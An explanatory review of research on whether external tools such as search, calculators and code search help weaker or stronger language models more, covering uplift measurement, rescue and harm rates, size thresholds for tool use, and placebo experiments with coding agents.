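# Do external tools help weak or strong AI models more? Complementarity and substitution between model capability and tools

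## What it means for a tool to complement or replace a model's ability

A language model can work with external tools, which are separate programs such as a search engine, a calculator or a code interpreter. Access to a tool usually changes how many tasks a model gets right, and the size of the change varies a good deal between models. Tool and ability are complements when stronger models gain more from the tool. They are substitutes when stronger models gain less, often because they can already do what the tool does. Both terms come from economics, where printers and ink are complements and butter and margarine are substitutes. Published results on language models show both patterns, so anyone choosing between a better model and better tools has to look at how the researchers measured the gain.

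### Models, tools, harnesses and skills

*What Are Tools Anyway?* (2024), a survey of the field, defines a tool as a function interface to a program that runs outside the model, where the model writes the call and its inputs. As Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains, the model can only write text requesting a tool, and separate software has to carry out the request. This software, called the harness, gives the model a list of tools, runs the calls and returns the results.

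*Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example of the exchange. While writing a sentence about 400 out of 1,400 people passing a test, the model writes a calculator request with the input 400 / 1400. The surrounding software pauses the model, does the division and inserts 0.29 into the text. The model then continues and writes "29%". The system allowed one such call per question. Current harnesses repeat the loop many times, and most people now call a model together with its harness an agent. Some use "scaffold" for all or part of the harness.

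A skill is a newer kind of aid. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced skills as folders of instructions, scripts and other resources that an agent can find and load when a task calls for them. Unlike a calculator, which returns an answer, a skill mostly provides advice that the model still has to follow, such as the order of steps in a laboratory analysis. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a large test of skills, requires each skill to hold expertise for a whole class of problems and never the solution to a particular test task, because otherwise the test would only show that the model can copy. Researchers measure the effects of skills and ordinary tools in the same way, so a skill counts as a tool for that purpose.

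### The paired test

Researchers measure what a tool contributes by running the same model on the same tasks with and without it. The success rate without the tool is the base score. The tool uplift is the score with the tool minus the base score, in percentage points, so a rise from 20% to 50% is an uplift of 30 points. In an ablation, researchers make the same comparison in reverse by removing one component from a finished system and measuring how far the score drops.

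Uplift has to be measured on the same model with and without tools, because a comparison between two models can also include the effects of different training. Schick and colleagues trained a model of 6.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, a rough measure of a model's size) to make tool calls. For the control, they set the probability of starting a call to zero and changed nothing else. On ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, the model scored 14.8% with calls switched off and 40.4% with calls switched on, an uplift of 25.6 points. GPT-J, the model they had started from, scored 7.5%. If they had compared the finished system with GPT-J, the gain would have appeared to be 32.9 points, including 7.3 points that came from the extra training rather than access to a calculator.

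Comparisons between models also need to keep the harness the same. Li and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 in two harnesses, Anthropic's own Claude Code and the open-source OpenHands. The base scores were nearly equal, at 43.0% and 42.1%, but skills added 18.2 points in Claude Code and 11.1 in OpenHands. Had the two results been listed under different model names, a reader would have attributed the seven-point difference in uplift to the models. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that a test of an agent measures the harness and model working together. Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore plan to run every model in every harness and compare models only within the same harness in *SkillBuffBench*, a proposed skills test that has not yet produced results.

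The tools that both arms of a test share can also distort the result. If one harness already has good built-in tools, an added skill will seem to do little, because the agent needed it less. Dong and colleagues deal with this by specifying the tools for each task and giving every harness the same ones. In most modern experiments, the agent "without the tool" lacks only the tool under study and still has others. *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* (2026), for example, compares tools that expose the structure of a code base with grep, a plain text search. *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (2026), which studies agents that diagnose faults, uses the lowest of several levels of tool as its baseline. Such studies measure how much a better tool improves on a cruder one, and that gain can be small even where having no tool at all would be disastrous.

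### The interaction

One paired test gives one uplift. To learn whether a tool is a complement or a substitute takes at least two models and so four scores. An invented example:

| | Without the tool | With the tool | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| Strong model | 60% | 75% | 15 points |
| Gap between the models | 40 points | 25 points | −15 points |

The interaction is the stronger model's uplift minus the weaker model's, here 15 − 30 = −15 points. Equivalently, it is the change in the gap between the two models when both get the tool, which here narrows from 40 points to 25. The tool is a substitute if the interaction is negative and a complement if it is positive. If the interaction is zero, the tool gives both models the same uplift, so the effects of model and tool add.

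"Substitute" has a weaker meaning here than in ordinary speech. The strong model in the example still gains 15 points from the tool, so taking the tool away would make no sense. The tool also doesn't replace the model, since a calculator can't solve word problems by itself.

Whether a tool counts as a complement or a substitute also depends on the scale. In the example, the weak model failed 80% of the tasks without the tool and the strong one failed 40%, so the strong model had less room to improve. Li and colleagues report both the plain uplift and the normalized gain, which is the uplift divided by this failure rate, or headroom. The normalized gain is 37.5% for both models (30/80 for the weak one and 15/40 for the strong one), so the interaction disappears on that scale.

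"Complementary" has another meaning in work on human tool use. In *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, Krakauer (2026) uses the word only for tools, such as maps, that leave their users with a competence they keep when the tool is gone.

### Three questions that people run together

Studies disagree, even within one field, about the interaction between model capability and tools, meaning whether uplift falls as models get stronger. *The Tool Illusion* (Lou, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that operate websites, describes two earlier studies that reached opposite conclusions. Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and concluded that weaker models benefit more, while Prabhu and colleagues (2025) reported the reverse with other tools and models. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) reports that written skills have a larger relative effect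 on smaller models, such as GPT-5.4 nano compared with GPT-5.4. Part of its score measured how well the model followed instructions, which inherently favours runs with a skill, so the sizes of the gains are less reliable than their order.

Tools can replace a model's ability on one task and complement it on another, even within one experiment. *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* reports results for four of Alibaba's Qwen models. When the task was to locate a fault, the structured tools beat the baseline for the three weaker models but not for the strongest, so they acted as a substitute for ability. When the task was to name the type of fault, an added layer of tools that analyses the evidence raised scores by 4.3 points for the smallest model and by 4.9, 15.0 and 23.0 points for the larger ones, so it acted as a complement.

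**Can a weak model with tools match a strong one without them?** This question matters to a buyer with a limited budget. Answering it means comparing two scores on the diagonal of the table, 50% and 60% in the invented example. Schick and colleagues compared their small model with tools to GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger, without them. The small model scored 40.4% on the ASDiv word problems, against 14.0% for GPT-3. On Web Questions, a set of factual questions, it scored 26.3% against 29.0%, and they attributed much of the shortfall to a simple search engine that often returned poor matches. These results don't show whether tools help weak or strong models more, because GPT-3 was not given the calculator or the search engine and might have gained more from both.

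*How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* shows that tools can help a weak model more than a strong one without bringing it up to the strong model's level. The agents had to find the functions in a code base that a bug report concerns, and the score is the share of cases with a correct function among an agent's ten candidates. Structural tools raised the score of a 4-billion-parameter model from 11.4% to 21.4%, and that of a 32-billion-parameter model from 28.9% to 31.4%. The small model gained four times as many percentage points, but with the tools it still scored well below the large model using text search alone.

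Suppose a tool raises a weak model's score from 40% to 60% and a strong model's from 50% to 80%. The tool is a complement because the strong model gains more, but the weak model with the tool still beats the strong model without it. A headline that a small model with tools has overtaken a large model therefore doesn't show whether the tools complement or replace the model's ability.

An average over several models can hide whether a tool makes some of them worse. In one set of tests, Lou and colleagues gave five models website tools that GPT-5-mini had written. On WebArena, a benchmark built on simulated websites, the weakest model, GPT-5-nano, rose from 24.4% to 28.6%, while the strongest, GPT-5, fell from 52.9% to 50.9%. Chance could explain much of a two-point drop on fewer than 800 tasks. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026)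 found a larger loss, this time for the weaker model. They gave two image-reading models a tool that crops and enlarges part of a picture. Averaged over six benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL fell from 48.4% to 42.2% and Qwen3-VL rose from 53.0% to 61.2%. Only the stronger model had trained with this tool before its release, so familiarity may explain the difference as well as ability does.

### Rescues and harms

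Uplift is a net figure because a tool can cause failures as well as fix them. For example, a search might return a wrong page that leads the model to abandon a correct answer. The base score, as a fraction, is p. The rescue rate r is the share of the model's failures without the tool that become successes with it, and the harm rate h is the share of its successes without the tool that become failures with it.

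The score with the tool then has two parts. Out of the 1 − p of tasks that the model failed before, it now solves a share r. Out of the p that it solved before, it keeps a share 1 − h. Together that makes (1 − p) × r + p × (1 − h). Subtract the base score p and what remains is

uplift = (1 − p) × r − p × h.

For example, a model might solve 40 out of 100 tasks without a tool. With the tool, it solves 30 of the 60 it had failed, so r is 0.5, and fails 2 of the 40 it had solved, so h is 0.05. It now solves 68 tasks, an uplift of 30 − 2 = 28 points.

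Ma and colleagues derive this relation and correctly call it an accounting identity. It holds for any model, tool and set of tasks because it only sorts the tasks into groups and counts them. They also split both the rescues and the harms by whether the model called the tool. The split matters because offering a tool adds its description to the text the model reads, so a model can fail a task it used to solve even without calling the tool.

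Rescues and harms can be counted the same way for other additions to an agent. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, tested a program that warns an agent when a tool's result looks wrong. In one environment, the program raised the completion rate on tasks with one kind of planted error, and the agent still completed every task it had completed without the program. In control runs with no planted errors, they found both rescues and harms. An uplift near zero can mean that a tool has no effect, or that it rescues many tasks and harms about as many.

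Rescue and harm rates need more care than uplift because an agent's results vary from run to run. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 50% of the time on another. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks of the 50% kind, once without a tool and once with a tool that has no effect. It solves about five tasks each time, but about half of the tasks it failed without the tool now succeed, and about half of those it solved now fail. The measured rescue and harm rates are therefore both near 50%, even though the tool does nothing. These errors cancel on average in the uplift, but separating chance from the tool's effect in either rate requires repeated runs of each task with and without the tool.

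### Why uplift can rise with ability and then fall

Suppose first that the tool never does harm, so that h = 0 and uplift is (1 − p) × r. A stronger model has a higher p and therefore less headroom (1 − p), which lowers uplift. It may also be better at using the tool, by making the right request, detecting a bad result and trying again, which raises r and therefore uplift. Uplift grows from one model to the next only if r grows by a larger factor than headroom shrinks. Equivalently, uplift rises with ability where r′/r is greater than p′/(1 − p), with primes denoting derivatives with respect to ability.

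Weak models can easily meet that condition because their headroom is large and shrinks slowly in proportion, and their rescue rate, r, can start near zero. In experiments by Schick and colleagues, for example, models below about 775 million parameters mostly scored the same with tools as without. For strong models, the condition becomes hard and then impossible to meet because r cannot exceed 1. The uplift therefore can never exceed the headroom, so a model that already solves 90% of the tasks cannot gain more than 10 points from any tool.

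Harm makes the fall steeper because the term p × h multiplies the harm rate by the share of tasks that the model could already solve, and that share is larger for a stronger model. The table lists three hypothetical models to illustrate both effects, and its last row repeats the strong model with a higher harm rate.

| Model | Base score p | Rescue rate r | Harm rate h | Rescued, (1 − p) × r | Lost, p × h | Uplift |
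|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 9 points | 0.2 points | 8.8 points |
| Middling | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 30 points | 2 points | 28 points |
| Strong | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 7 points | 4.5 points | 2.5 points |
| Strong, more harm | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 points | 9 points | −2 points |

From the weak model to the middling one, headroom shrinks by a factor of 1.5, from 0.9 to 0.6, but the rescue rate grows fivefold, so uplift more than triples. From the middling model to the strong one, headroom shrinks by a factor of 6, while the rescue rate grows by a factor of only 1.4. Uplift therefore falls sharply, even though the strong model is the best of the three at using the tool on tasks it would otherwise fail. A researcher who tested the weak and middling models would find an interaction of +19.2 points and correctly call the tool a complement. Another who tested the middling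 and strong models would find −25.5 points and, also correctly, call it a substitute. Some of the disagreement between published studies may arise this way, though the studies that Lou and colleagues contrast also used different tools, which alone could explain their disagreement.

The last row shows that even a low harm rate can make a tool lower a strong model's score. A tool lowers the score whenever h/r is greater than (1 − p)/p. At a base score of 0.9, this threshold is one ninth, so with a rescue rate of 0.7, any harm rate above about 8% lowers the score. The weak model, at a base score of 0.1, would score lower only if the harm rate were more than nine times the rescue rate. A tool that misleads both models equally often can therefore raise the weak model's score while lowering the strong model's.

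The numbers above are invented. The identity holds by definition, but it does not determine how r and h change from one real model to another, and other assumptions give curves of other shapes. If every model can use the tool equally well, so that r stays flat, and the tool does no harm, uplift falls from the start as models get stronger. A study that tests only weak models may miss the fall.

The rescue rate r in the identity also doesn't follow directly from skill with the tool, because the tasks it is measured on change. A stronger model fails fewer tasks, and those it still fails tend to be harder. Ma and colleagues repeatedly measured how often a call to a crop-and-enlarge tool led to a right answer as two image-reading models went through further training. This share rose substantially on the fixed set of tasks that the model had failed at the outset, but barely improved on the tasks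 that it still failed without the tool at each later stage. Since r is measured on the tasks the model still fails, it may stay flat while the model gets visibly better with the tool.

At least three results in the coding study fit the predicted hump. Structural tools added 5.9 points for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 10.0 points at 4 billion and 2.5 points at 32 billion. This pattern is only suggestive, because several of the models, including those at 4 and 32 billion, did well enough from the bug report alone to trigger the study's preset warning for memorised code. A model that remembers where the bug was has less use for a tool that helps to find it.

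## Does useful tool use appear only in larger models?

If uplift first rises with ability, some models should be too weak to benefit from tools. *Toolformer* (Schick et al., 2023) gave early evidence of this, reporting that most tools made no difference to its smallest models and began to help at about 775 million parameters. Later work complicates that threshold, since some models many times larger gained nothing from tools and some smaller ones learned to call them.

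### The Toolformer experiment

The training data came largely from the model itself. Schick and colleagues gave GPT-J a few written examples for each tool and had it insert possible calls into a large body of web text. They ran every call and measured how well the model predicted the next words when given the call and its result, the call alone, or no call. They kept a call only if including its result lowered the prediction error by at least a set margin compared with the better of the other two cases. GPT-J then trained further on the text with the remaining calls, which taught it when to call a tool and what input to give it.

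Toolformer tested the effect of model size by applying its method to GPT-J and to four GPT-2 models with 124 million, 355 million, 775 million and 1.6 billion parameters. The models could use a question-answering system, a calculator and a Wikipedia search engine. Most of the gains first appeared in the 775-million-parameter model, so the threshold could lie anywhere between 355 and 775 million parameters.

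Wikipedia search was the exception and helped even smaller models answer factual questions. Schick and colleagues suggest that it is easier to use than the other tools. The models could also have had more practice with it. In the training text made with GPT-J, Wikipedia searches outnumbered calculator calls by more than 50 to one at every filter setting they list, and over a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calculator calls.

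Larger models solved more tasks without tools, but they also used the tools better, so even GPT-J, the largest model given tools, scored much higher with them than without. In the main experiment, tools raised GPT-J's scores by an average of about 26 points on three sets of arithmetic problems, 12 on three sets of incomplete factual statements and 5 on three sets of factual questions. GPT-J mostly used Wikipedia search for the factual questions, so the tool that helped the smallest models also produced GPT-J's smallest gain. On arithmetic, tools and model capability were complements across the whole range of models tested. But GPT-J solved at most 15% of the arithmetic problems without the calculator, so nearly all the room for improvement remained, and the experiment could not show whether the gain would shrink in stronger models.

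Size seems not to have been the only limit, because the same model gained more from the same tool when it called the tool more often. A language model normally continues with the most likely next piece of text. Under that rule, the trained GPT-J called the tool on only 8.5% of the Web Questions, and its score rose from 18.9% to 19.3%, a gain of 0.4 points. Schick and colleagues then let it start a call whenever the marker that opens one was among the ten most likely continuations. With this change, it called the tool on every question and scored 26.3%, a gain of 7.4 points.

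### Large models that gained nothing

If size were enough, models far above the threshold should benefit from any sensible tool. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Tool-Assisted Generation Strategies* (Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023) tested four such models: Flan-UL2 (20 billion parameters), two versions of Flan-PaLM (62 billion and 540 billion) and GPT-3. It used few-shot prompting, with three, five or seven worked examples of tool use in each prompt, rather than training the models to call tools. Across 342 experiments, the models could use Google Search for two sets of questions that require several facts and a calculator for two sets of arithmetic questions.

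Jacovi and colleagues differed from earlier studies mainly in how they tested models without tools. Researchers often take the prompt designed for the tool, switch the tool off and use the result as the baseline. But the best way to solve a problem alone may be quite different from the best way to solve it with a tool, and a poor baseline makes the tool look better than it is. Jacovi and colleagues therefore tested several ways of working without tools. In one, the model reasoned step by step to an answer. In others, it saw the tool-use examples but had to write the tool's output itself, for instance by inventing search results. Step-by-step reasoning and the main variant of the second approach each did better about equally often, so a study that used only one of them would often have set the baseline too low.

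The apparent gains mostly vanished against these baselines. A method without tools had the best average score in 10 of the 16 combinations of model and data set. Tools also gave no visible advantage to the larger model. They scored best on two of the four data sets with the 62-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM and on one of the four with the 540-billion-parameter version. *Few-shot tool-use doesn't really work (yet)* (Jacovi, 2024) reports that tools also failed to help on the questions where they should matter most, those about rare entities or with difficult calculations. Some tool methods used ten times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as methods without tools.

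Most of the mistakes came from incorrect tool calls, and fewer came from poor search results or bad reasoning from good results. These models were large enough to solve many of the problems unaided, but a few examples in a prompt did not teach them to call tools correctly. Jacovi considers training models to use tools more promising than prompting them with examples, and the models in this study predate the time when such training became routine.

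The study also raises a doubt about Toolformer's gains from tools, since Schick and colleagues did not include a baseline in which the model was prompted to reason step by step. Such prompting might not have helped GPT-J much, though. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) report in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that it beat ordinary prompting on mathematical word problems only in models of roughly 70 to 100 billion parameters. Larger models of that generation therefore had an alternative to the calculator that GPT-J probably lacked. This supports the view that capability substitutes for tools in the largest models, even if small models also fail to gain from them.

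### Training small models to call tools

Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested the role of training more directly in *Tool-R0*. They trained models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters to call tools, using no human-written examples. They used self-play, in which two copies of one model improve by working against each other. One copy, the Generator, writes a user's request, a menu of tools and the correct call. The other, the Solver, sees the request and the menu and has to produce the call.

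Acikgoz and colleagues reward the Generator most for tasks at the edge of the Solver's ability. The Solver tries each task eight times, and the Generator gets the full difficulty reward if 25% to 75% of the attempts succeed. Easier and harder tasks receive a smaller difficulty reward, and tasks the Solver never solves receive none, since they may be faulty. After each round of training, the Generator writes 10,000 tasks, a filter keeps 2,000, and the Solver trains on those from easy to hard. The cycle runs three times.

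Self-play training raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's average score on five benchmarks from 24.85% to 47.84%, a gain of 22.99 points. The 0.5-billion-parameter version gained about 15 points and the 3-billion one 4.53. (The printed averages differ by up to about half a point from averages calculated from the five benchmark scores, but the order is the same.) After training, the 0.5-billion model beat the untrained 1.5-billion one, and the 1.5-billion model beat the untrained 3-billion one. The 1.5-billion model also reached between 43.6% and 46.1% when Acikgoz and colleagues trained it on four existing collections of tool-use examples, so the effect does not depend on self-play.

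Training can outweigh size in bigger models too. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) trained Qwen3 models on verified demonstrations of tool use and tested them on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service jobs. The 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 32.5 to 74.6, and the 14-billion-parameter model's from 33.4 to 76.8. Training added more than 40 points to each model's score, while the larger model scored only about one or two points higher than the smaller one.

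### Calling a tool correctly and solving more tasks

None of these gains is a tool uplift, because each compares a model before and after training, with tools available both times. The Tool-R0 scores also reflect practical use less than they appear to, because the benchmarks only check whether the tool's name, parameters and parameter values match a reference answer. A model can pass by requesting a weather report correctly, without ever having to use the report. It could also make every call correctly and gain nothing, if it already knew the answers or misread the results.

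Models do seem to need to call tools properly to solve more tasks with them. *TEA-Bench* (2026) tested nine models in emotional-support conversations, with and without tools. Those with strong reasoning and tool-calling skills improved substantially with tools, while some that were weak at calling tools improved little or got slightly worse. But models with fewer than 775 million parameters can still benefit. In *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?*, a model with 600 million located more of the relevant code when it had structural tools.

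A proper test of uplift across sizes comes from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that call for web searches, calculations and several steps of reasoning. Żywot, Chen and de Rijke (2026), in *Can Small Agent Collaboration Beat a Single Big LLM?*, gave Qwen3 models a web searcher, a code runner and a "mind map" for storing intermediate findings. These are the results with the models' explicit reasoning mode switched off:

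| Model size (parameters) | Without tools | With tools | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 6.1% | 13.3% | 7.3 points |
| 8 billion | 6.1% | 10.3% | 4.2 points |
| 14 billion | 7.3% | 17.6% | 10.3 points |
| 32 billion | 9.7% | 25.5% | 15.8 points |

Żywot and colleagues write that tools gave larger and more consistent gains than explicit reasoning, "particularly for smaller models". This compares tools with reasoning, not small models with large ones, and the largest model had the largest gain in the table. With reasoning on throughout, the 4-billion-parameter model gained nothing from tools, while the three larger models gained between 10 and 12 points.

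The study's headline result is that a 4-billion-parameter model with tools can outperform a 32-billion-parameter model without them. The best small model, a 4-billion variant with extra training in following instructions, scored 18.2% with tools, while the 32-billion model scored 12.7% when reasoning without them. Because this comparison changes both model size and tool access, it is compatible with tools being complements to capability, meaning that they help stronger models more.

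The evidence for complementarity here is moderate. GAIA's test had 165 questions, so the 8.5-point difference in uplift between the smallest and largest models amounts to 14 questions. To save memory, Żywot and colleagues used one model for every role, including the searcher and the programmer, so the 32-billion-parameter model had a searcher of the same size. Part of its larger uplift may therefore come from having better tools.

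Still, differences in room for improvement cannot explain the result, because all four models failed more than 90% of the questions without tools. The larger model's normalized gain, the share of the gap to a perfect score that it closed with tools, was about 17%, compared with 5% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

*Enabling Extensible Embodied Capabilities with Tools* (2026) found the opposite pattern when the same two Qwen3 sizes controlled an agent doing household chores in a simulator. Tools raised the 8-billion-parameter model's success rate by 52 points, from 20% to 72%, and the 32-billion-parameter model's by 40 points, from 37% to 77%. Each gain was just under two thirds of the possible improvement. Apparently both sizes could use these tools about equally well, and the larger model gained less because it started with a higher success rate. On GAIA, by contrast, using the tools well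 was difficult.

### Strong models that ignore a useful tool

A capable model can also fail to benefit from tools because it doesn't call them. *MCP-Flow* (2025) reports that Qwen3 and GPT-4o often answered GAIA questions from memory even when they had tools, and that results improved when a separate trained model wrote the first call. Żywot and colleagues describe a similar case. Asked for the smallest number of phone towers that would cover a row of houses, the 32-billion-parameter model wrote a program and correctly answered 3. With its reasoning mode on, it tried to solve the problem without running code and answered 0.

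*LOMEKWI* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026) tests this behaviour in two experiments. In the first, an agent has to open between nine and eleven locked doors within a limited number of actions. Searching a door yields a random key and a random part. One pair of parts makes a machine that produces the key to any door, but the instructions don't mention the machine. The agent can look for the machine or keep searching until it has found all the keys. With ten doors, finding all the keys by searching takes about 39 actions on average and the limit is 47, so this approach usually works, but the agent can run out of actions.

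They split success into parts that they could measure separately:

- Curiosity (C) is the share of games in which the agent at some point holds the right parts.
- Recognition (R) is the share of those games in which it goes on to build the machine.
- Efficiency (E) is the share of games with a machine that it wins.

If G is the share of all games that the agent wins without building the machine, then

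success = C × R × E + G.

This too is an accounting identity, and it shows how overall success can hide a decline in tool use. Suppose a weak model has C = 0.9, R = 0.5 and E = 0.8, and wins 20% of its games the slow way. The machine adds 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 36%, so the model wins 56% of its games in total. For a stronger model with C = 1, R = 0.2 and E = 0.9, the machine adds half as much, 18%, but the model wins 60% of its games the slow way, for a total of 78%.

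The real models, each tested in 180 games, roughly followed this pattern. Success, curiosity and efficiency generally rose with size, but recognition fell. Claude Opus 4.8 built the machine less often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 built it less often than the 4-billion version. Ignoring the machine can be the right choice, because collecting keys is quicker on average for some numbers of doors and parts.

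In the second experiment, models did not have to build a tool, only decide whether to try one. They had to do long division with numbers of 8 to 16 digits and had between 4 and 20 tools with meaningless names. One tool returned the answer and the rest returned nothing, but the prompt did not reveal that any of them was useful. The 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 found the working tool in 29% of cases and the 27-billion-parameter one in 2%, while their overall success rates were 46% and 88%. The small model could rarely do the division, so it tried the tools. The large one solved 157 of 180 problems without a tool, and always finding the working tool could have raised its success rate by at most 12 points.

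However, the 32-billion-parameter model from the older Qwen3 series did need the tool. It found the tool in only 6% of cases and solved none of its 180 problems without it.

Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues then told the models that exactly one tool could solve the problem, without naming it. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 found the tool in 60% of cases and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 in 85%. Adding this one sentence to the prompt undid most of the decline, which shows that the larger models could already find the tool. The researchers attribute the remaining dip among middle-sized models to overconfidence, based on call counts and transcripts, but they did not test the models' confidence directly. Ordinary harnesses tell a model what each tool does, so the effect may be weaker in practice.

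### What "emerges at scale" can still mean

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They also apply the term to any technique that does not help, or does harm, until a model is large enough. Toolformer's calculator fits that definition. But Wei and colleagues add that the size at which an ability appears is not fixed, and that better training data may lower it. For example, in one study they survey, training models to follow instructions hurt those with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at about 70 to 100 billion. Another team soon obtained the same behaviour from smaller models of a different design.

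The 775-million-parameter figure is likewise best read as the size at which one training method, with one call per question and a particular set of tools, began to raise scores on particular tests. Tool-R0 shows that a smaller model can learn to write correct calls, but it doesn't show that the model would then solve more of Toolformer's arithmetic problems. The direct test would be to retrain the original GPT-2 models with a better method, which none of these studies did.

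A sharp threshold can also be partly an effect of scoring. Wei and colleagues point out that all-or-nothing grading can make steady improvement look sudden. If a useful call requires getting four independent things right, raising the probability of each from 50% to 90% raises the call's success rate from 6% to 66%. Wei and colleagues consider this explanation incomplete because sudden gains also appear on tasks where the model only has to choose from a set of answers.

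Size may still matter more for some parts of tool use than for others. Cai (2026), in *Think Big, Search Small*, studied search agents in which one model divides up a question and another does the searching. A trained searcher with 1.7 billion parameters was as accurate as a frontier model in that role and used 37% fewer tokens. Cai recommends putting capacity into the model that delegates. Żywot and colleagues conclude that performance on GAIA depends mainly on the coordinating model's capacity. These findings suggest that planning a long series of tool calls is more likely than making a single call to emerge only in larger models.

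## Experiments that separate what a tool supplies from what the model does with it

A tool can raise a model's score only if it returns something the model lacked and the model acts on it. If a strong model gains little from a tool, it may have needed little help, or it may have ignored what the tool returned, and the size of the gain alone doesn't show which. Researchers have therefore begun to alter what tools return, for example by substituting random results or the right answer, and to measure how different models respond.

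### A placebo for coding tools

The most careful experiment of this kind is *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?*, in which Saurav Bellam tested how well nine open models find the code that must change to fix a reported bug. Six were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and three were Google's Gemma 4 models. The 500 tasks came from SWE-bench, a collection of real issues and fixes from 12 Python projects, and Bellam used none of them while developing the test. Each agent had up to 30 turns to explore a project and submit a ranked list of locations. A run counted as correct only if the first ten locations included every function that the real fix changed. Each model attempted each task five times under each main condition, to average out differences between runs.

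All the agents could search text with grep, read files and list folders. Some also had an embedding search, which returns the ten pieces of code closest in meaning to a query. Others had graph tools, which find a function by name and list the code connected to it, and others had both. In a placebo condition, the agent had the full set of tools, with the same names, output format and turn limit, but the added tools displayed only random pieces of code from the same project. Comparing the real tools with the placebo isolates the value of the information they return, and comparing the placebo with the basic tools alone shows the effect of merely having more tools.

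Bellam fixed the hypotheses, statistical tests and criteria for success before running the main experiment. These are the results for grep alone and for the full set of tools:

| Model | Grep alone | Full tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 1.3% | 7.2% | 5.8 points |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 8.9% | 16.6% | 7.7 points |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 11.4% | 21.4% | 10.1 points |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 15.7% | 22.5% | 6.8 points |
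| Qwen3, 14 billion | 28.2% | 35.4% | 7.3 points |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 28.9% | 31.4% | 2.6 points |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 14.6% | 22.6% | 8.1 points |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 18.8% | 25.4% | 6.6 points |
| Gemma 4 12B | 21.6% | 22.7% | 1.2 points |

(The gains come from unrounded scores, so some differ by 0.1 from the difference between the columns.)

The planned test of the size trend compared the average gain at 1.7 and 4 billion parameters with the gain at 32 billion. The smaller models gained 6.3 points more (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 8.9), so the tools were substitutes for ability on this scale. However, the gain at 32 billion narrowly missed statistical significance after Bellam corrected for running 27 tests. The gains also didn't decline steadily with size. The 14-billion model gained about as much as the 1.7-billion one, and with the full tools it outscored the 32-billion model.

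Part of the small models' gain came from formatting. With grep alone, the 4-billion-parameter model wrote at least one location in a valid form in 44% of its runs. With the full tools, which print locations in the required form, it did so in 83%. Among runs with a valid location, its gain shrank from 10.1 points to 2.4, and a gain that small could be chance. Bellam therefore also checked whether the agents had named the right files, which takes no special format. On that measure, the gain still shrank as the models grew, and more smoothly, from 18.2 points at 4 billion parameters to 12.7 at 8 billion, 4.4 at 14 billion and 2.4 at 32 billion.

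Most of the improvement came from the embedding search. Only the 14-billion-parameter model clearly located more functions when it also had the graph tools. The search relies on a separate 0.6-billion-parameter model, so some of the tool's apparent contribution comes from that model's ability to match code to a description.

Eight of the nine models scored higher with the real tools than with the placebo. For most of them, the placebo and grep alone gave about the same score, so the gain came from the information and not from having more tools. The placebo's random output lowered the scores of two small models, by 2.0 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 4.4 points for Gemma 4 E2B. As a result, E2B scored 12.5 points higher with the real tools than with the placebo, but only 8.1 points higher than with grep alone. Comparison with a placebo can therefore overstate the value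 of a tool's information for a model that random output misleads.

Vendors often promote such tools as a way to make a small model do a large one's work. Bellam preregistered a version of that claim, predicting that the 4-billion-parameter model with all the tools would score at most 5 points below the 32-billion-parameter model with grep alone. Over 1,250 tasks, the small model scored 4.6 points lower, but the margin of error included deficits of up to 6.0 points, so the claim failed. The deficit depended on the wording of the instructions. On the 500 main tasks, it was 7.4 points with the original prompt and 4.3 and 0.4 points with two paraphrases.

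### Exposure and conversion

To find out why the largest Qwen3 model gained so little, Bellam separated two steps. Exposure is the share of runs in which the tools displayed all the code that needed changing. Conversion is how often a model that sees this code then submits it.

Exposure is easy to count from the logs, but conversion is harder to measure because the runs in which an agent comes across the right code may simply be the easier ones. Its success in those runs would then overstate the value of seeing the code. Bellam therefore controlled what the models saw. Before the agent's first turn, a script inserted ten lines of results from one text search. In one version, these included the definitions of the right functions, and in the other, all ten lines were decoys. The difference in score between the two versions is the effect of showing the model the right definitions once.

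That effect will be small if the model would have found the code anyway. To allow for this, Bellam fitted a line across tasks, relating the rise in score to the share of runs in which the model would not otherwise have seen the code. The slope is the conversion rate. A rate of 0.09 means that for every 100 runs in which the model saw the code only because of the inserted line, it got roughly nine more right.

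| | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure with grep alone | 27% | 37% | 63% |
| Exposure added by the tools | 23.5 points | 23.2 points | 5.3 points |
| Effect of showing the right code once | 6.9 points | 16.4 points | 21.4 points |
| Conversion rate | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
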